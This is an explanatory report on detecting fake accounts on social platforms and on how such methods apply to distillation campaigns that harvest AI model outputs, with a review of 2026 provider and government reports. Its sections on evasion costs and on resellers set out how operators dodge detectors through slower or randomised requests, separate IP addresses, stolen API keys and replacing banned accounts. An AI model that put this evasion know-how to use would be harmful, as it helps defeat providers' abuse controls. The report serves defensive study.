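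*Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes Sybil detection from Sybil tolerance, which means limiting what someone can gain from extra accounts without first identifying them. SumUp, for example, limits how many votes it counts from a poorly connected part of the network. Tolerance avoids accusing real users who keep separate accounts for work and family, but each service needs its own version. The limit also has to apply to a group of accounts together, or someone can still gain by opening more.

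### Discounting the links of careless users

SybilRank treats every friendship as equally good evidence. Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015), in *Íntegro*, instead gave less weight to the friendships of people who seem likely to accept fake accounts, whom they call victims. They trained a classifier on real users who had received requests from known fakes, using details such as the number of friends and how long ago the user had joined. The classifier estimates the probability that a user is a victim. If p is the higher of the two probabilities for a pair of friends, their link gets the weight

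w = min{1, 2(1 − p)}

A link counts in full if p is 50% or less, half if p is 75%, and a tenth if p is 95%. Trust then spreads as in SybilRank, except that each account passes more of it along the links that count more.

If attack edges are placed at random in a fast-mixing network, at most O(v log n) fake accounts rank as high as real ones, where v is the total weight of the attack edges. If 1,000 attack edges all lead to users whom the classifier gives a 95% probability of being victims, v is 100, and the bound is a tenth of SybilRank's. If the classifier gives every user a 50% probability, every link has full weight and the two methods are identical.

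The classifier was moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.70 on Facebook and 0.76 on Tuenti, but it still helped detect fake accounts. In one test, Boshmaf and colleagues replayed the friendships that 65 bots had made on Facebook, adding the attack edges one at a time. In another, they attached 3,068 simulated fakes to a network of 6,136 real users through 35,306 random attack edges. SybilRank's AUC fell close to 0.7 as the attack edges increased, while Íntegro's stayed above 0.92.

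A February 2014 test on Tuenti compared Íntegro with SybilRank by checking 100 accounts from each group of 20,000 in each ranking. Among the lowest-ranked 20,000, 95% of Íntegro's sample were fake, compared with 43% of SybilRank's. Some of the fakes that SybilRank ranked higher had more than 300 friends, while the average user had 254.

SybilRank's 43% is hard to compare with its 2011 result, when every account sampled from the lowest-ranked 50,000 was fake. The 2014 network included only people who had logged in on a particular day, which excluded dormant accounts. Tuenti was also using SybilRank by then, so reviewers may already have removed the fakes that were easiest to find. Comparing the two methods in 2014 is fairer because both were run on the same users.

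Íntegro is harder to manipulate than a classifier that looks for fake accounts directly. The operator of a fake account can change how it behaves, or introduce abuse so slowly that the classifier accepts a little more after each retraining. Operators cannot change the history of the real people they befriend, but they can choose whom to approach. A link to someone whom Íntegro classifies as careful would count in full. If that classification is correct, such people accept fewer requests, so the operator would have to send more.

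Attackers can do more damage if they know which trusted accounts the ranking starts from. When fakes befriended those accounts or people close to them, both methods ranked accounts poorly. SybilRank did slightly better than Íntegro in these cases, because in Íntegro, trust that reaches the fakes through low-weight links is less likely to flow back to real users. Choosing many trusted accounts at random makes them harder to guess, but staff have to check each one.

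These methods also can't be used on an account until it has made friends. In 2014, Boshmaf and colleagues left out everyone who had joined Tuenti in the previous 30 days. *Friend or Faux* (2020) presents SybilEdge, a method developed for new Facebook accounts that uses whom a new user tries to befriend and how those people respond. It achieved an AUC above 0.9 for users who had sent only a few requests. It also still performed well when some training labels were wrong and when fakes chose their targets in several different ways. However, the researchers set those patterns in advance, which makes the test easier than facing an operator who watches which accounts get banned and changes tactics.

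Graph neural networks use labelled accounts to learn how to combine an account's features with those of its neighbours, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. Because they learn from past examples, they are open to the same gradual retraining attack. An operator can also change two of their inputs at once by altering how the fake accounts behave and whom they befriend.

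## Behavioural detection on large platforms

Graph methods work poorly when fake accounts have many real friends or none. But an operator has to use the accounts, and that use leaves records. Yang and colleagues found that even the Renren Sybil accounts with no links to each other acted in coordination. At Facebook, detectors based on such records caught millions of accounts with few mistakes. These detectors work best against operators in a hurry, because an operator can often avoid them by doing less with each account.

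### Modelling one account's clicks

*You Are How You Click* (Wang, Konolige and colleagues, 2013) proposed detecting Sybil accounts from the order and timing of their clicks. A longer version, *Clickstream User Behavior Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), describes Renren's records for 9,994 Sybil accounts and 5,998 ordinary ones. Friend requests made up 41% of the Sybil accounts' clicks and less than 1% of those by ordinary users, who mostly looked at photos.

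About 70% of Sybil sessions on Renren lasted less than 100 seconds, while most ordinary sessions lasted several minutes. Renren's limits partly explain the short sessions. An account could send only 50 friend requests a day and view only 100 profiles an hour, so operators logged in to one account, quickly used up its allowance and moved on to the next.

The detector treats each account's history as a sequence of click types and the gaps between them, with the gaps sorted into five ranges from under a second to over 1,000 seconds. A short stretch might read "friend request, 1–10 seconds, friend request, 1–10 seconds, profile view". The software counts how often each run of up to five elements occurs. If c₁ⱼ and c₂ⱼ are the counts of run j for two accounts, the distance between the accounts is

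√(½ Σⱼ (c₁ⱼ − c₂ⱼ)²)

An algorithm then groups accounts with similar histories into about 100 clusters. Staff verify a few hundred real users, and every cluster that contains any of them counts as normal, while the rest count as Sybil. The detector can therefore flag a kind of abuse that nobody has labelled, as long as it differs from what real users do.

With 500 verified users, the detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary accounts and missed fewer than 4% of Sybil accounts. A version that used only the gaps between clicks missed more. About 10% of Sybil accounts clicked at human speed, either because people were running them or because someone had slowed the software down.

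Renren and LinkedIn tried the detector on new data in 2013. At Renren it flagged 22,000 of a million randomly chosen users, including a large group that advertised clothes and shoes with text inside images, which Renren's text filters could not read. Renren did not disclose how many of the flagged users were really Sybil accounts, but if the 0.7% error rate still applied, about 7,000 were real users. LinkedIn ran the detector on 40,000 users, including 4,000 its staff already suspected. It confirmed about 1,700 of the suspects as likely Sybil accounts and found 200 new ones. Many of the other suspects had odd names or links in their profiles but clicked like ordinary users.

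Fast, repetitive use is weaker evidence at an AI provider, because an honest business's software may send the same kind of request all day.

### Finding groups that act together

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for finding suspicious groups of Facebook accounts. Some operators sold "Likes" for Facebook pages and used the same accounts for many customers because accounts were hard to get. The method searches for at least n users who liked the same m pages, with the Likes for each page falling within a fixed period, such as a week. In practice, each user only has to match most of the pages. The search starts from randomly chosen Likes and repeatedly adjusts the pages and times to include more users, so it needs no labelled accounts.

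Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly selected groups that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013 and confirmed that all 22 had produced Likes deceitfully. Only five consisted of fake accounts. Another 13 involved malicious browser extensions, and the other four involved malware, stolen credentials or social engineering. CopyCatch had found accounts under common control, most of which belonged to real people. Facebook removed some of their recent Likes and stopped them from liking pages for a month.

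Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that users can repeat, such as logging in. Their system, SynchroTrap, records who did something, when, and with which object, such as a page or an IP address. Actions by two accounts match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of accounts A and B over a week is

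matched actions / (A's actions + B's actions − matched actions)

This is the Jaccard similarity, which runs from 0 (no matches) to 1 (every action matches). Suppose two accounts log in from the same IP address at these times:

| Day | Account A | Account B | Within an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 09:05 | 09:40 | Yes |
| Tuesday | 14:10 | 14:55 | Yes |
| Wednesday | 20:00 | – | No |
| Thursday | – | 11:00 | No |
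| Friday | 08:30 | 08:45 | Yes |

Each account has four logins and three of them match, so the similarity is 3/(4 + 4 − 3) = 0.6. Facebook keeps its threshold secret, but if it were 0.5, SynchroTrap would link the two accounts. If account B had logged in two hours later on Tuesday, the similarity would be 2/(4 + 4 − 2), or about 0.33, and SynchroTrap would not link them.

SynchroTrap then treats every connected set of accounts as a group. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three are in the same group, even if A and C have nothing in common. Facebook discarded groups with fewer than 200 accounts because its security team had found that almost all accounts in larger groups were malicious.

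In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security team checked random samples to estimate precision, the share of flagged accounts that really were malicious:

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
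| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's existing detectors for page likes, Instagram follows and logins had caught only about 253,000 of the 1.9 million accounts that SynchroTrap found in those three activities. Some of the accounts also ranked in the middle or near the top of SybilRank's list, so a reviewer working up from the bottom would have reached them late or never. As with SybilRank, these figures do not show how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

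An AI provider could use the same method on logins or requests, but a distillation campaign might be too small or too quick for Facebook's settings. The hypothetical developer with 200 accounts would be at the cutoff. A provider could lower the cutoff, at the risk of flagging more groups of honest customers. SynchroTrap compares accounts daily and combines the results about once a week, so a campaign could collect several days of exchanges before anyone noticed.

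Distillation also lacks the shared target that exposes sellers of Likes. A customer pays for Likes on a particular page, so many accounts have to like that page. A developer distilling a model can divide the prompts so that no two accounts ask the same question. The provider then has to rely on shared resources or broader patterns in the prompts.

### Classifying an account by its connections

Facebook removes most abusive accounts early. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for finding the ones that remain. According to Xu and colleagues' slides about the work, Facebook took down 1.3 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration.

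The system, DEC, uses information that an account's owner can't easily control. Spammers can choose how many friend requests they send, but not how many their friends send. DEC therefore ignores an account's own details and looks at what it is connected to, such as friends, groups, photos, devices and IP addresses, and at the connections of those. It summarises these in more than 20,000 numbers, such as the average age of the friends' accounts. An earlier experimental model that considered whether an account posted links flagged almost everyone who did.

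With so many inputs, DEC needs a large number of labelled examples, and expert labels are expensive. Facebook first trained a neural network on over 30 million accounts that automatic rules, user reports or known attack patterns had marked as abusive, along with a large sample of presumably harmless accounts. These labels were 90–95% precise when checked. The network learned to condense the 20,000 inputs into 32 numbers. Facebook then trained a second model on those numbers, using 240,000 accounts that human reviewers had labelled.

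Xu and colleagues tested DEC on 30,000 abusive and 30,000 harmless accounts that had passed Facebook's earlier checks. With the threshold set for 95% precision, DEC caught half of the abusive accounts. A model based on the accounts' own behaviour could not reach 95% precision at any threshold.

At the same threshold, precision would be much lower on the real platform than in the test, because far fewer accounts there are abusive. In the test, DEC caught about 15,000 abusive accounts and wrongly flagged about 800 of the harmless ones, or 2.6% of them. Among a million accounts of which 5% were abusive, it would catch 25,000 abusive accounts and also flag about 25,000 harmless ones. In actual use, DEC's precision stayed above 97% for the month studied, so Facebook must have set a stricter threshold, which catches fewer abusive accounts. During that month, 3.8% of accounts were abusive. Xu and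 colleagues estimate that it would have been 5.2% without DEC, which means DEC removed about 27% of the abusive accounts that other systems had missed.

Attackers had sometimes adapted to new detectors within hours, but Facebook reported no such cases after it introduced DEC. The share of abusive accounts that DEC caught also held steady, though Xu and colleagues tracked this for only a month.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that DEC is less effective on accounts with few connections. Accounts at an AI provider usually have no friends or groups, and an operator who gives each fake account its own virtual card and residential proxy leaves even fewer connections to examine.

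### Labels and coordinated real users

Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues point out in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* that detectors trained on labelled accounts can't detect attacks that the platform's staff missed when they labelled the data. Renren had already banned all the Sybil accounts in the Renren data, so the low error rates apply to the kinds of abuse it already knew how to find. Facebook partly avoided this problem by having experts label randomly chosen accounts. But this helps only if the experts can recognise abuse, and a single account used for distillation may look entirely normal.

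The results of a bot detection test also depend on which honest users it includes. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that these tests often give inflated results because they choose honest users at random. It recommends using people who post as often as bots but show no signs of coordination. For an AI provider, a fair test would include businesses with large automated workloads, since they look much more like a distillation campaign than the average chat subscriber does.

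A platform can also be right to suspect coordination among accounts that belong to real people. *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* describes Facebook users who handed over access tokens, which let a service act through their accounts. The service used the tokens to give its members fake likes and comments.

Legitimate users can also look coordinated. Employees in one office may share an IP address and all start work at nine, and some IP addresses in Facebook's login records had more than 100,000 users in a single day.

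### Fake accounts run by language models

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) notes that language models can write or reword posts at almost no cost, with grammar, vocabulary and coherence close to those of human writing. An operator can therefore give every fake account its own style. The paper uses 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts to examine how well account history could still identify bots if text became useless as evidence. An operator can't rewrite an account's history but can buy an older account on the grey market.

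Timing may remain useful for longer. According to *TRACE-Bot* (2026), accounts run by language models often still post, repost or reply at short, regular intervals. Its detector measures this with data compression, because a repetitive sequence of actions compresses to a smaller size than a varied one. The detector uses signs of machine-written text only as supporting evidence, since the output of current models can evade detection.

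However, operators can make their accounts' timing less regular. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that detectors often fail as bots take on new personas, and recommends sending uncertain cases to human reviewers instead of relying on fixed thresholds.

A developer running a distillation campaign could use a language model to reword prompts and vary when each account sends them, but the developer would still need the same number of exchanges.

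### What evasion costs

An operator who needs a fixed number of exchanges can send fewer requests from each account only by using more accounts or taking longer. The number of accounts needed is

exchanges needed / (requests per account per day × days each account lasts)

Wang and colleagues estimated how active a Sybil account could be if its operator imitated real users perfectly. They looked at the most unusual real users in each normal cluster, since a Sybil account could behave like them without being flagged. Ninety-nine percent of these users made at most 10 clicks a day on activities attackers rely on, such as sending friend requests. Renren allowed 50 friend requests a day, so an operator who cut back to 10 would need five times as many accounts to send the same number.

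With a similar limit of 10 requests a day per account, the hypothetical distillation campaign would need 300 days to collect 600,000 exchanges from 200 accounts, compared with 30 days at 100 requests a day. Finishing in 30 days would take 2,000 accounts. But a limit this low would also affect many honest customers.

A developer may need fewer accounts if it accepts bans than if it slows its accounts down to avoid detection. If accounts that send 100 requests a day last five days before the provider bans them, each yields 500 exchanges and the developer needs 1,200 accounts. That is fewer than the 2,000 slow accounts, even if the provider never bans any of those. But if the fast accounts last only two days, the developer needs 3,000, and slowing down becomes the better choice. Behavioural detection therefore puts more pressure on operators when the provider bans accounts quickly.

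Operators lose less by randomising request times than by slowing down, but random timing doesn't hide busy accounts that share an IP address. Suppose two accounts on one address each send 100 requests a day at random times. On average, one would send about eight requests within an hour of each request from the other, so SynchroTrap would find plenty of matches. If each account sent only one request a day, the chance of a match would be about 8%. Operators of busy accounts therefore have to pay for separate addresses. However, two honest businesses sharing an address would also match by chance, so a provider would need a much shorter matching window or other evidence.

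Group detection can make extra accounts much less useful. In an example from Beutel and colleagues, CopyCatch flags 20 users who like the same five pages, with the Likes for each page falling within a week. Suppose an operator wants 1,000 accounts to like the same 100 pages, for a total of 100,000 Likes. If the operator handles the pages one at a time, all 1,000 accounts can like the first four, but only 19 can like each of the other 96 without being flagged, for a total of 5,824 Likes. After that, each page can gain only about three Likes a day. A different assignment of accounts to pages might do better, but finding the best one was an unsolved mathematical problem.

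Cao and colleagues proved that SynchroTrap limits how many accounts can use one object, such as an IP address, without being caught, but the limit is too high to matter in practice. If a week is divided into one-hour windows, the limit is the number of ways to choose 84 hours out of 168, or about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. The real maximum may be far lower, but the proof does not show by how much.

Forcing operators to evade detection still helps the provider. Each additional account needs credentials and a payment method, and may reveal a link to the others. A slower campaign also gives investigators more time, and some of the data may come from a model the provider has since replaced. These obstacles matter most to a developer who needs hundreds of thousands of exchanges. Someone who needs 6,000 examples of a narrow skill could collect them in three days with 200 accounts, each making only 10 requests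 a day.

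## Reports of real campaigns against AI providers

Some real campaigns have used each account about as lightly as that, while others have sent hundreds of requests a day from each one. These figures come from reports that AI companies and the US government published between February and September 2026, and nearly all of them concern Chinese developers. The reports leave little doubt that people collect models' answers through fake accounts on a very large scale. They are weaker evidence of who ran each campaign, and weaker still of how much the collected answers contributed to any finished model.

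### February to July 2026

Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges it reported in February to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly targeted programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and grading, but it used some prompts to request harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those topics. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

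The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each over the full campaigns, but the average varied widely between developers. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if that means fewer than 1,000, each averaged more than 3,400 exchanges. Anthropic did not publish how long the campaigns lasted.

Google reported a smaller case the same month. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, a single campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. In a memo to the US Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to do this.

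In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By the summer, Anthropic had also publicly accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign yet against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing US technology to build its new model, Kimi K3. AI researchers objected that US officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

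### The September reports

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies also wrote that distillation was the core of how these companies developed models, and they thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web points out that this is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

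Anthropic published a longer account of its own cases the same month. It named seven developers, adding Xiaomi and SenseTime to the agencies' list and leaving out StepFun. For five of them it gave totals:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
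| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February figure. Alibaba, which was not in the February report, accounts for four fifths of them. Without Alibaba, the count rose from about 16 million to 39 million, and better detection could explain part of that increase. DeepSeek's increase is harder to explain that way, because Anthropic counted about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as in the whole campaign it reported in February.

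These are counts of requests, and the number of training examples is smaller. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its model-training software. A long programming task can take dozens of exchanges, so if the average were 50, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about three million tasks.

OpenAI reported its case on 30 September. According to Johnson, the company noticed a little suspicious activity on 1 July, which grew to 16,000 prompts fitting the same pattern from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation that day. The prompts were meant to expose the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it did not know whether all the activity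 was related.

### Requests per account

Anthropic published exchanges, accounts and days for four episodes, and Johnson gives them for two days of the campaign against OpenAI. Dividing the first number by the other two gives the average load on an account:

| Episode | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 857 |
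| Zhipu extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot relaying customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

An account that sends 857 requests a day sends one about every 100 seconds. No one could type that many, but a business's software could easily send them. Zhipu's 282 a day could come from one programmer using a coding agent, a model that works through a programming task by itself and may send a new request after every file it reads or command it runs. The average account in Moonshot's relay, at five or six requests a day, looks like an occasional chat user's.

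A daily limit would therefore affect some of these campaigns much more than others. If each account could send only 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500, and Zhipu about 770 instead of 273. The average account in the other three episodes would have stayed well below the limit.

These averages can understate how heavily each account was used. Anthropic does not say how many of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts were active at the same time. If each lasted only one day before a ban, about 540 were in use on any given day, and each sent about 56 requests. Anthropic attributed over three million exchanges to Zhipu during the same ten days. If all of them went through the 273 accounts, Zhipu's average rises to about 1,100 per account per day. In the OpenAI case, the four prompts per user include only those that matched the suspicious pattern,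 and the same users may have sent others.

The text of the requests could look ordinary too. Moonshot was forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, so people with real tasks had written most of what those accounts sent. A provider looking for repetitive, specially designed prompts would have found few in this traffic. The remaining sign was that several thousand accounts, most of which seemed to be in Singapore and Japan, had something in common. All five groups had more than 200 accounts, the smallest group size that Facebook's SynchroTrap system considered, though Zhipu's had only slightly more.

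### Resellers and stolen keys

Most of the developers Anthropic described reached Claude through proxy resellers, which quickly replace banned accounts. Just Security reports that within hours, new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. Resellers also spread their accounts across Anthropic's own API and the cloud companies that offer its models, according to Anthropic's February report, so no single ban shuts them down. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks the first.

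Several developers can share one reseller's accounts. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in the second pool of accounts that Alibaba used. Resellers' accounts also carry traffic unrelated to distillation. A network of fake dating apps used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, mostly through accounts from Chinese proxy networks. That is about 170,000 a day, more than five times the rate of Moonshot's relay. Heavy traffic through a reseller is therefore not enough to show that anyone is training a model on the answers.

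Some resellers use stolen API keys. An API key is a secret string of characters that the provider uses to identify which customer to charge. Programmers sometimes leave keys in apps or public code, and thieves search for them. A stolen key belongs to a real customer with a normal payment history, so no check at sign-up can catch it, and banning the account cuts off the victim. In an extortion case that did not involve distillation, Anthropic found that criminals had used one company's stolen key for about three weeks. At 857 requests a day, a single key would yield about 18,000 exchanges in that time.

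The agencies also describe a cheaper method that requires no theft, in which developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of programmers. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, so sharing it among more people lowers the cost of each exchange.

### Answers collected from other people's use

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek both sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. DeepSeek picked out customers who were using coding tools such as Claude Code. The customers got better answers than they might otherwise have had, and the developers could keep copies for training without having to think of useful prompts themselves. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges.

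Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models but saved their conversations and ran them through Claude afterwards. It had offered a new model free for a trial period, which it then extended. Most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi planned the trial to collect conversations for this use. The timing fits, but companies often give new models away to attract users.

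These practices also exposed customers' private information. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data among the requests, and in one case working login details for a Russian government database. Its staff could see this information only because the requests had reached Claude, so they probably did not mistake ordinary traffic for relaying. But Anthropic did not name the customers, so outsiders cannot ask them which service they thought they were using.

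Data vendors sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The vendors had got them from apps and routing services that people used to reach Claude. By the time a developer buys such a transcript, the exchange is over, and the provider's logs contain only an ordinary person's requests for help. To cut off this supply, the provider would have to act against the intermediary that saves the conversations, and that intermediary may have many honest customers.

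Anthropic reports that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training. That is plausible, since a company with its own models would normally sell them too. But reselling Claude in China can be profitable in itself, and Anthropic does not report finding the saved exchanges in MiniMax's training data.

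The counts of fake accounts don't clearly cover any of these bought or saved transcripts. If a reseller's customers make a million requests for their own purposes and the reseller sells the transcripts, a developer who buys them may get a million examples without appearing in the provider's figures.

### How the providers identified the developers

In February, Anthropic said it had attributed the three campaigns with high confidence by comparing IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own services. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans.

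A match with named employees is much better evidence than a shared IP address, because several customers of one reseller may use the same addresses. The mixed traffic in Alibaba's second pool shows how easily a provider could attribute one developer's requests to another. Anthropic evidently separated some of the requests, but it did not explain how or say how many of the 151 million exchanges it could tie directly to Alibaba.

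Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the companies have not published the underlying data. They have a reason to withhold it, since an operator who learns how a campaign was detected can avoid the same mistake next time. But in the same report, Anthropic listed web domains and a network address for the dating-app fraud so that others could look for them, and it listed none for the distillation campaigns. OpenAI told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

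Two providers have separately accused Moonshot of trying to obtain hidden reasoning, and they describe similar techniques. That makes each accusation more credible, though perhaps by less than it seems, because the companies exchange information about such attacks. One may have told the other what to look for and whom to suspect. Anthropic also found DeepSeek using the technique, and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so some of the 15,000 suspicious users could have been working for someone other than Moonshot.

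The providers also have an interest in how people read these reports. The accused companies compete with them, often at much lower prices. Anthropic supports US controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and argued in February that rapid Chinese progress does not mean the controls have failed, because much of it depends on capabilities taken from American models. The reported number of exchanges is not enough to establish this, because showing how much of a model's ability came from Claude would require knowing what else went into its training.

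The government's advisory is not a fully independent source. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed hard for the investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The White House also has its own reasons to press the issue. Its April memo came a month before Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions. An analyst quoted by ASIS International said beliefs in Washington about China's rise in AI were shaping policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

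Such interests probably distort the choice of cases and the conclusions more than they distort the raw counts. Anthropic would gain little by inventing a figure as exact as 5,380 accounts. But it decides which traffic to call a distillation attack, and its totals seem to include work such as cleaning data and building training software.

The counts also leave out undetected campaigns. Operators who send few requests per account are presumably the hardest to find, so the typical account may send fewer requests than the table suggests. The focus on China may partly result from how developers get access. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so they have to hide who they are. An American developer could distil Claude through a paid account in its own name. This would break the terms of service, but it would not require thousands of fake accounts and might go unnoticed.

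### Errors of date in the government's advisory

The advisory contains claims that anyone can check against public release dates. The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve American models that, they write, DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek released V3 and R1:

| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
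| **DeepSeek V3** | December 2024 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The list also includes preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from the spring of 2025. At least eight of the twelve models therefore came out after R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 DeepSeek released during 2025, and Claude 3.7 could have contributed to some of those. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, too late for "mid-2025". Either the stated period is too short or the agencies combined evidence from several campaigns.

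The advisory's most widely reported claim is that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024, when the only listed models available were from the GPT-4 family. DeepSeek may well have used their outputs, but the list's entries on Claude, Gemini and Grok are irrelevant to the $5.6 million.

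Two of the agencies' other claims have similar problems. The agencies say MiniMax improved its M2 model with data from Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Here too, a later version of M2 might explain the discrepancy. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download under a licence that allows people to build on it. Training on its outputs would not require a fake account or break a provider's rules.

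Because of these mistakes, a model's presence on one of the advisory's lists is poor evidence that it was used to train a particular Chinese model. The campaigns may still have taken place, and Anthropic's reports describe several of them in more detail.

### Replies from China

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. China had responded similarly to the July accusations against Moonshot, insisting that its AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

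General denials like these do not answer the charges about false identities, stolen keys and customers' requests sent abroad without their knowledge.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave a more specific reply about Kimi K3. Shen quotes his sarcastic post, which said that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 1 July and Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Nobody could train such a model from scratch that quickly, so Fable is unlikely to be the source of most of K3's capabilities. But a developer can add data from a new teacher in the last stage of training, and MiniMax had switched to a new Claude model within a day. At its average rate from May to July, Moonshot would have collected about 3.5 million exchanges in two weeks, though it would also have needed some of that time to train on them. The campaign against OpenAI peaked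 more than a week after K3's launch, too late to contribute much to the model.

Anthropic's own report gives a stronger reason to doubt the accusation. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic, which has the logs, said that only one of the misuse cases in its September report involved a Fable or Mythos model. The only attempt on Fable that the report describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic also said that the great majority of requests in Moonshot's relay went to Opus, an older line of models. These accounts are inconsistent unless the agencies had evidence that Anthropic did not publish, or Moonshot bought Fable transcripts from a reseller.

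## What fake accounts cost and whether the price can be raised

A campaign can survive any number of bans as long as new accounts cost less than the data they yield is worth. Researchers who bought fake Twitter and Google accounts in the early 2010s paid between 1 and 50 cents each. Prices for AI accounts are less well documented, but resellers often charge far less than the provider for what they say is the same model. Making accounts more expensive helps most if the provider also closes them before they send many requests.

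### Prices on social platforms and email services

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account. Merchants filled 70% of orders within a day, often with accounts they had registered weeks or months earlier.

Sign-up checks raised the price somewhat. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, versus $30 without one. Phone checks raised the price more. The same merchants advertised Facebook accounts for 10 cents each without a phone check and for 45 cents to $1.50 with one. When Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA, merchants failed 92% of the time, but they kept trying and still registered thousands of accounts.

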